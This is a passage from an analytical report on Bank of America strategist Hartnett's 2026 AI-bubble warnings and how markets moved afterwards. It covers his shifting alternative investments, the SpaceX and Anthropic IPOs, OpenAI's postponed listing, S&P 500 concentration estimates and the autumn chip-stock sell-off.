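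In the opening pages of the note, Hartnett and colleagues mention India only as a sign of trouble, because the rupee had fallen to a record low. Parameter also lists the rupee's weakness as evidence of financial stress. That seems an unlikely reason to buy Indian shares, although a weak currency does make them cheaper for foreigners.

The mention of renewables and critical minerals may come from another Bank of America report, published in January. Longport's *Perfect combination to hedge against AI bubble* describes the bank's advice to buy clean energy, electricity grids, critical metals and defence companies instead of expensive AI shares. A writer or an automated summary could have combined the two reports, but that's a guess, and it doesn't explain the mention of India.

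The January idea isn't much of a hedge, since it could lose value when AI spending disappoints. The bank chose energy, grids and metals because AI needs them. If companies stopped building data centres, demand for all three would grow more slowly, and shares in those sectors could fall along with Nvidia's. Those shares may still be a cheaper way to bet on AI, and the companies do have other customers.

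Hartnett mentioned India favourably in mid-June, about three weeks after the May note, but as part of a currency trade that had little to do with replacing AI shares. Dong Jing (董静), in *“空头”美银Hartnett“更悲观”了* (2026), reported that his list of contrarian "peace" trades included emerging-market currencies, especially those of India and Indonesia. Hartnett expected these trades to gain if the conflict with Iran ended. India imports most of its oil, so if peace made oil cheaper, the country would need to buy fewer dollars, which would support the rupee.

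Hartnett's regional pick for shares was Latin America. According to Bu Shuqing, he said in October that it could be the next leader among international markets because its shares were still 35% below their record, while those in the United States, Europe, Japan and the rest of Asia were at or near theirs.

### The case for and against India

Other investors do make the argument that NewsBytes credited to Hartnett. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, said in April that the world had "a monomaniacal focus, which is AI", Business Today (2026) reported. India's computer services companies let investors take part in the 1990s technology boom, but Sharma sees no such role for India in AI. As a result, foreign investors have lost interest in the country and treat it as an "anti-AI" investment.

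Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, sees India as a possible winner if investors move out of AI shares. His argument is mostly about what could make them leave. Outlook Money reported his concern that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had borrowed tens of billions of dollars in the bond market in 2026. He also cited an estimate by the credit-rating firm Moody's that the largest hyperscalers had committed to pay $662 billion in future data-centre rent that did not yet appear on their balance sheets.

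Even if Wood is right about AI, India gains only if the money that leaves AI shares goes there, and frightened investors often choose cash. Money market funds, which work much like savings accounts, took in $166.4 billion in the week before Hartnett's note of 8 October, the most since April 2020. That figure overstates the fear, because investors had withdrawn $118 billion from cash funds the previous week as they adjusted their holdings at the end of the quarter. Over the two weeks, the funds still took in about $48 billion more than they lost.

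India's computer services companies sell programming and office work that AI can increasingly do, so they could lose business if AI succeeds and recover some of it if AI disappoints. This supports Sharma's "anti-AI" label better than India's lack of AI companies does. But it also makes buying Indian shares partly a bet against the technology, which might not suit an investor who expects AI to succeed while AI share prices fall.

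Expensive oil and higher US yields are further problems, because both tend to weaken the rupee. A foreign investor's return depends on the currency as well as the shares:

return in dollars = (1 + return in rupees) × (1 + change in the rupee) − 1

If Indian shares rise 10% and the rupee loses 8% against the dollar, the investor makes only 1.2%.

In August 2026, fund managers ranked India as their least-favoured market in Asia. A contrarian like Hartnett might see that as a reason to buy, since investors who have already sold can't sell again. But a contrarian bet also depends on something changing investors' minds, which for India would probably be cheaper oil or a fall in AI shares that didn't bring other markets down too.

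### Returns since May

Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦), in *最优“AI泡沫交易”* (2026), gives returns up to mid-August from an issue of the Flow Show. Returns for the S&P 500 and world shares are measured from 26 May, the first trading day after the warning. Those for oil and commodities are calculated in the table from their year-to-date gains at the start and end of the period. Oil was up 70.4% for the year on 22 May and 43% in mid-August, so it fell 16% between those dates (1.43 / 1.704 = 0.84). The bond figures are estimated from the change in yield.

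| Investment | Period in 2026 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 26 May to mid-August | +4% |
| World shares | 26 May to mid-August | +3% |
| Cash | 22 May to mid-August | just under +1% |
| Commodities | 14 May to mid-August | −2% |
| Oil | 22 May to mid-August | −16% |
| 10-year US government bond | mid-May to early October | −7%, or about −5% with interest |
| S&P 500 | 22 May to 3 November | just under +2% |

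Cash did better than commodities, oil or bonds. Commodities as a group lost very little over the summer while oil fell far more, so other raw materials must have risen.

The S&P 500 makes up about 61% of world shares, so the first two rows imply that shares outside the United States gained about 1.5%. Because of rounding, that figure could be off by about two percentage points either way. It covers rich countries as well as emerging markets.

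Money flows suggest that most investors did the opposite of what Hartnett advised on consumer shares. Li Jia (李佳) reported in *美银Hartnett：“战术避险”至11月中旬* (2026) that in one week of late October investors took $2.1 billion out of consumer funds and $1.6 billion out of utility funds, each the second-largest weekly withdrawal on record. They also took $7.5 billion out of funds that hold small US companies and put $18.8 billion into technology funds.

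Companies that adopt AI did better for a while. In late August, Hartnett noted that the big AI spenders and chipmakers had been lagging behind them, and he expected this to continue until the 30-year US yield fell below 5%, according to Dong. By early October, the largest AI companies were leading the market again.

These results are a poor test of most of the advice. Hartnett recommended buying only emerging markets and commodities immediately, and "structural" implies years, not months. He recommended the rest for after a bubble had burst, which had not happened by August. An alternative to AI shares also needs to hold its value when they fall, even if it lags behind them in a boom. The sell-off in November is therefore a better test, and US government bonds offset some of the losses then.

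### How the advice changed

Hartnett's alternatives are also hard to score because he changed them so often. In October 2025 his team called gold and Chinese shares the best protection against an AI bubble, according to The Edge Singapore. The table lists his recommendations from then on.

| Date | What Hartnett favoured |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gold and Chinese shares |
| 22 May 2026 | Emerging markets and commodities; consumer shares and small AI adopters after the bubble |
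| 29 May | After a peak, long-dated bonds and beaten-down shares |
| Mid-June | Consumer and European shares, property trusts, gold, cryptocurrency, Indian and Indonesian currencies |
| Early August | Makers of everyday goods, property trusts, small companies, biotech, the dollar |
| Mid-August | AI shares combined with consumer shares; no bonds or dollars |
| Late August | Gold and natural resources |
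| Early October | 30-year US government bonds, small companies, property trusts, Latin American shares |
| 4 December | The dollar for now; chipmakers, consumer shares, copper and other commodities later |

Hartnett repeatedly favored consumer shares, but his reason for owning them and his view of when to buy changed. In May he suggested buying them after the bubble ended. In August he thought a final surge in the economy would lift them while the bubble was still growing, as a similar surge had lifted emerging markets in 1999.

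His view of bonds changed even more. In early August his long-term position was to own shares and bet against bonds, according to Bu. A week later he also recommended betting against AI companies' bonds, because the companies planned to spend over $1 trillion and would have to borrow much of it. Bond yields kept rising until October, so avoiding bonds was good advice.

With the 10-year yield at 5.33%, Hartnett then reversed his advice and told clients to "buy humiliation", this time meaning bonds, Bu reported. One fund of very long-dated US bonds had lost 65% since March 2020, and the ten-year return on long-dated government bonds was −2%, the worst in a century. He thought AI companies' bonds might soon attract buyers too, with Oracle's long-dated bonds yielding 8.4% and Meta's 7.5%.

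A higher yield makes a bond a better purchase because the buyer earns more while holding it. At 5.33%, the 10-year yield could rise by about 0.7 percentage points over the next year before the price loss cancelled out the interest. But Hartnett admitted that yields would probably fall by one or two percentage points only in a recession or a credit failure. Those conditions, which make the strongest case for government bonds, would also hurt Oracle's bonds the most.

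By 4 December he was telling investors to wait until spring. Yicai's (第一财经) *美银：市场正闪现2008金融危机与日本房地产泡沫破裂前信号* (2026) reported that he would buy again once the Federal Reserve had stopped raising interest rates and there had been a clear-out of the most crowded investments. He would then buy chipmakers, consumer shares, copper and other commodities, all of which depend on a growing economy.

That plan assumes that the US economy avoids a recession. Hartnett's reasons included faster growth in the cash value of the economy, about 8% a year since 2020 compared with 6% since 1980, and his belief that the government would support AI to stay ahead of other countries. But by his own count, 12 of the Federal Reserve's 16 rounds of rate rises in the past 70 years ended in a hard landing, meaning a sharp slowdown or a recession.

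## What happened to the listings, to concentration and to share prices after the warning?

By 5 December 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic had listed, and OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027. The AI Big 10 had probably slipped to about 38% of the S&P 500. Adding all three companies at their latest values would bring the group to about 43%, below Hartnett's 48%. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, but on 3 December the S&P 500 was within 1% of its level on the day of the warning.

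### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling about 555.6 million shares at $135 each, which valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, according to San Antonio Post's *U.S.-NEW YORK-SPACEX-IPO* (2026). CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* reported that the shares opened at $150 on 12 June, and the company ended the day worth $2.1 trillion. Fitzgerald's August article puts the money raised at $86 billion. The extra $11 billion almost certainly came from the underwriters' option to buy 15% more shares, a common term in large IPOs.

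SpaceX's shares fell below their $135 offer price in July but later recovered. By 19 November the company was worth about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report. That was 10% more than its IPO valuation but 7% less than its value at the end of its first day of trading.

Anthropic set its share price on 18 November. It offered 980 million shares at $83, of which existing shareholders sold about 24 million and the company sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriters then used their full option to buy more, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi*. Reports of more than $100 billion probably include the shares that Anthropic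 sold privately at the same time.

Anthropic's IPO was the largest in history, but investors had expected a higher price. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion after first hoping for $2 trillion.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They dropped below $83 within a week, Terrats (2026) wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* That valued the company at less than $1.5 trillion. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which works out at roughly $120 a share and $2.2 trillion for the company. Only about 6% of its shares were on sale, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers could move the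 price a lot.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Raised, with the underwriters' option | about $86 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Share of the company sold | about 5% | about 6% |
| Value after the first day | $2.1 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Latest value | $1.95 trillion (19 November) | about $2.2 trillion (4 December) |

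Reports of Anthropic's value differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value $450 billion lower than the Associated Press's, though both used the closing price of $97. Dividing each value by the price gives about 13.4 billion shares for Bhuiyan and 18 billion for the Associated Press. The larger count, which the table uses, probably includes shares that employees and investors have a right to receive but don't hold yet.

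### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI said on 8 June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO and was announcing it because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). A confidential filing lets the regulator review a company's documents before the public can read them. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI could still have listed in September.

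OpenAI went back to private investors instead. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, which was still almost 50% above the $852 billion that investors had accepted in March, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). By the start of November it was seeking no more than $20 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported that some investors had reduced their commitments at the deadline, leaving about $11 billion secured.

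The round was still open a month later. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reported that OpenAI had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027, and that some analysts thought it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter, and it forecast revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027. A valuation of $1.25 trillion would be 36 times the 2026 forecast or 12 times the 2027 forecast, so the price depends on revenue tripling in a year. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter. If all of that loss was cash, a $20 billion funding round would cover less than five months of losses at that rate.

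Kitson attributes the postponement to Anthropic's IPO, whose lower price made investors doubt OpenAI's. In this case a weak market delayed a giant listing, the reverse of the fear in May that such listings would bring the market down.

### Concentration in early December

The S&P 500 was worth about $66.5 trillion at the start of December, an estimate based on its 22 May value of $66.9 trillion, adjusted for the market's return since. US shares were up 8.8% for the year on 22 May and 8.2% in the 3 December note by Hartnett and colleagues.

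The value of the AI Big 10 is harder to determine. The Associated Press gave values for the three largest on 19 November. Since May, Apple had risen from $4.4 trillion to $5.1 trillion and Microsoft from $3.1 trillion to $3.8 trillion, while Nvidia had fallen by a third, from $5.4 trillion to $3.6 trillion. Alphabet ranked below Nvidia, so it was worth at most $3.6 trillion, down from $4.7 trillion in May.

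The values of the other six companies have to be assumed. In the central estimate below, Broadcom, AMD and Micron fell by a third, as Nvidia did, and Amazon, Meta and Tesla were unchanged. That puts the ten companies at $24.4 trillion on 19 November, when the index was worth about $64.4 trillion. In the low estimate, all seven companies without a published value, including Alphabet, fell by a third. In the high estimate, Alphabet was worth $3.6 trillion and the other six had risen 10% since May. All three estimates assume that the ten companies' share of the index stayed the same from 19 November to early December.

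| Group, as a share of the S&P 500 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Big 10 | 34% | 38% | 41% |
| With SpaceX and Anthropic | 38% | 42% | 44% |
| With OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | 39% | 43% | 45% |

Only the first row describes the real index, because none of the three newcomers was in the S&P 500. The other rows include the newcomers at full value, using the share formula from the 48% calculation.

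In the central case, falling share prices reduced the group's share by two to three percentage points between May and December. Adding SpaceX and Anthropic raises it by about three and a half points. They would have added a little under three at their offer prices, and the rest comes from gains in their share prices since then. OpenAI would add one more point. The net increase since May is about two points, compared with the eight that Hartnett's figure implied.

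The three newcomers together were worth about $5.4 trillion, far more than May's reasonable estimate of $3.75 trillion, mostly because Anthropic's value had doubled. Despite these larger listings, the group still fell short. Using Bhuiyan's lower share count for Anthropic would lower the final result by less than half a point.

The group could have reached 48% on 19 November only if its six companies other than Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alphabet had been worth almost 30% more than in May. Three of those six make chips, and chip shares were slumping at the time.

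### The autumn fall

The Nasdaq Composite, an index of Nasdaq-listed shares weighted mostly toward technology companies, set a record in October, after chip shares had already begun to fall. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks the main chip companies listed in the United States, fell more than 10% in October and again in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). It fell by a quarter over the two months.

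AI shares dropped sharply on Friday 30 October, the deadline for OpenAI's investors. Several large technology companies had just reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts expected, which was bad news for the chipmakers because their sales depend on that spending.

The worst day was 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic began trading two weeks later.

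The S&P 500 fell much less, by about 5% between 3 and 19 November, going by the annual returns in Hartnett's notes. Even that was a loss of roughly $3.6 trillion, nearly 40 times what Anthropic raised. Some investors may have sold shares to buy Anthropic's, but their selling can have caused only a small part of the fall.

Shares then recovered. The S&P 500 gained about 3% in the two weeks after the largest IPO on record, and by 3 December it was about 0.6% below its level on 22 May, the day of the warning. AI shares dropped again on 4 December, which left the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187, just below its close on 5 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). A government report the same day showed that the US economy had lost 6,000 jobs.

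In his argument about concentration, Hartnett treats the ten companies as one bet, but from May to November Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, lost a third of its value while Microsoft, one of its biggest customers, gained a fifth. That fits a pause in building better than weak demand for AI. The split also explains how chip shares could lose a quarter of their value in two months while the S&P 500 ended up roughly where it had been in May.

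### Hartnett's calls from June to December

Hartnett stayed cautious for most of this period, though his reasons changed. The Bull & Bear Indicator was at 9.2 in June, 9.7 in August and 8.8 in early October, well above the sell threshold each time. US shares still rose over the summer.

By June Hartnett had added politics to his list of dangers. According to the headline of Zhao's report on his note that month, the fate of the bull market depended on the midterm elections and Iran. Hartnett's general rule was that voters and bond investors end booms. Voters can do so by electing politicians who tax, regulate or block what the boom depends on, which in 2026 meant data centres above all.

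His best call came in the autumn. His 3 December note was the eighth in a row to advise investors to avoid risk. He published no weekly note in the last week of November, so the run must have started around 8 October, close to the Nasdaq's record. Around the end of October he advised staying defensive until mid-November, according to the headline of Li Jia's report. The S&P 500 lost about 5% in the first weeks of November, and investors who took that advice would have missed most of the loss.

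In November Hartnett reportedly called the elections "peak AI". If he meant that AI share prices had peaked, the PHLX index is consistent with that so far, but Anthropic's rise to $2.2 trillion a month later is not. If he meant that political support for AI had peaked, a month is too short to tell.

A week after the Nasdaq's 5.5% drop, Hartnett's team also wrote that many investors sounded pessimistic but very few had bet on a fall or cut their holdings. Share funds worldwide were taking in money at a record rate of $1.4 trillion a year, including $222 billion for technology funds, according to 金融界's *美国银行研报称全球股票基金今年流入1.4万亿美元创纪录* (2026), a Chinese report of 13 November. The team described these flows as considerable support for prices, but they could also mean that a lot of selling was still to come.

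MacroBusiness' *Hartnett does 2027* (2026) quotes a fairly calm base case for 2027 from Hartnett's employer, in which world shares rise 4–8%, profits grow by less than 10% and oil falls to $76 a barrel. But Hartnett thought investors were underestimating the chance of a hard landing, and wanted them to hold more government bonds, property, gold and shares in the most creditworthy companies. He was also telling clients to stay out of risky assets for the time being.

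On 3 December he set three conditions for becoming more optimistic: the Federal Reserve had to finish raising interest rates, the danger of a credit failure among AI borrowers had to pass, and a soft landing (slower inflation without a recession) had to be in sight. He also told clients how to recognise a soft landing early in 2027. If the dollar, bond yields and oil prices peaked, then emerging-market shares, homebuilders and retailers should rise in response. If those shares didn't move, he would take it as a sign of recession.

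Other strategists disagreed. Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley said the same week that it was time to buy shares because the next phase of the bull market was starting, according to the German market report *BofA-Hartnett* (2026). He expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates by less than investors feared.

### Did the fall have the causes he named?

In May Hartnett expected inflation of 4–5% to bring higher interest rates, and a surge in bond yields to end the boom. Reuters gave three different reasons for the drop of 5 November in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their plans, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow the building of data centres. (Explanations given on the day of a fall are often guesses, but these three fit what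 was happening to OpenAI and to the chipmakers.)

Hartnett was right that interest rates and bond yields would rise. The Federal Reserve was raising rates by December, and he counted ten central banks expected to do so that month.

The timing fits his explanation less well. The Nasdaq set its record in the same month that yields reached their highest level since 2002. When technology shares fell in November, US government bonds gained value, so yields were falling rather than surging. In late November and early December, technology shares rose while the 10-year yield went back above 5%.

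High yields may still have done damage more slowly, by raising the cost of borrowing. Hartnett described this process in early December in a chart he called the "cycle of pain". Lower interest rates make borrowing cheaper, so AI companies build more, shares rise, richer households spend more and inflation picks up. The Federal Reserve then raises rates, lenders demand more from risky borrowers, AI companies cut their spending and share prices fall. At the time, he placed the economy at the point where rates were rising but had not yet affected lending or AI spending.

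Reuters's first reason, financing, is part of this process, and so are the cuts in spending plans at the end of October. Investors' withdrawals from bonds issued by financially strong companies over three weeks were also the largest since the tariff scare of April 2025. Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off are separate because they would exist at any interest rate, although a higher rate makes a doubtful project look worse. Hartnett's May argument didn't include the midterms, but he warned about them in June, nearly five months before the vote.

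To support his claim that bond investors end bubbles, Hartnett compared the real yield on 10-year US bonds (the yield after inflation) in earlier crashes. It was about 4% when Japanese shares peaked around 1990 and when the dotcom boom ended in 2000, and about 3% when the US mortgage crisis broke in 2008. In late November 2026 it was 2.9%. Three cases with two different thresholds are weak evidence for a danger level, and one of them matches US yields with a Japanese bubble. Still, borrowing had become about as expensive, after inflation, as it was in 2008, and AI companies depended on debt much more than they had a few years earlier.
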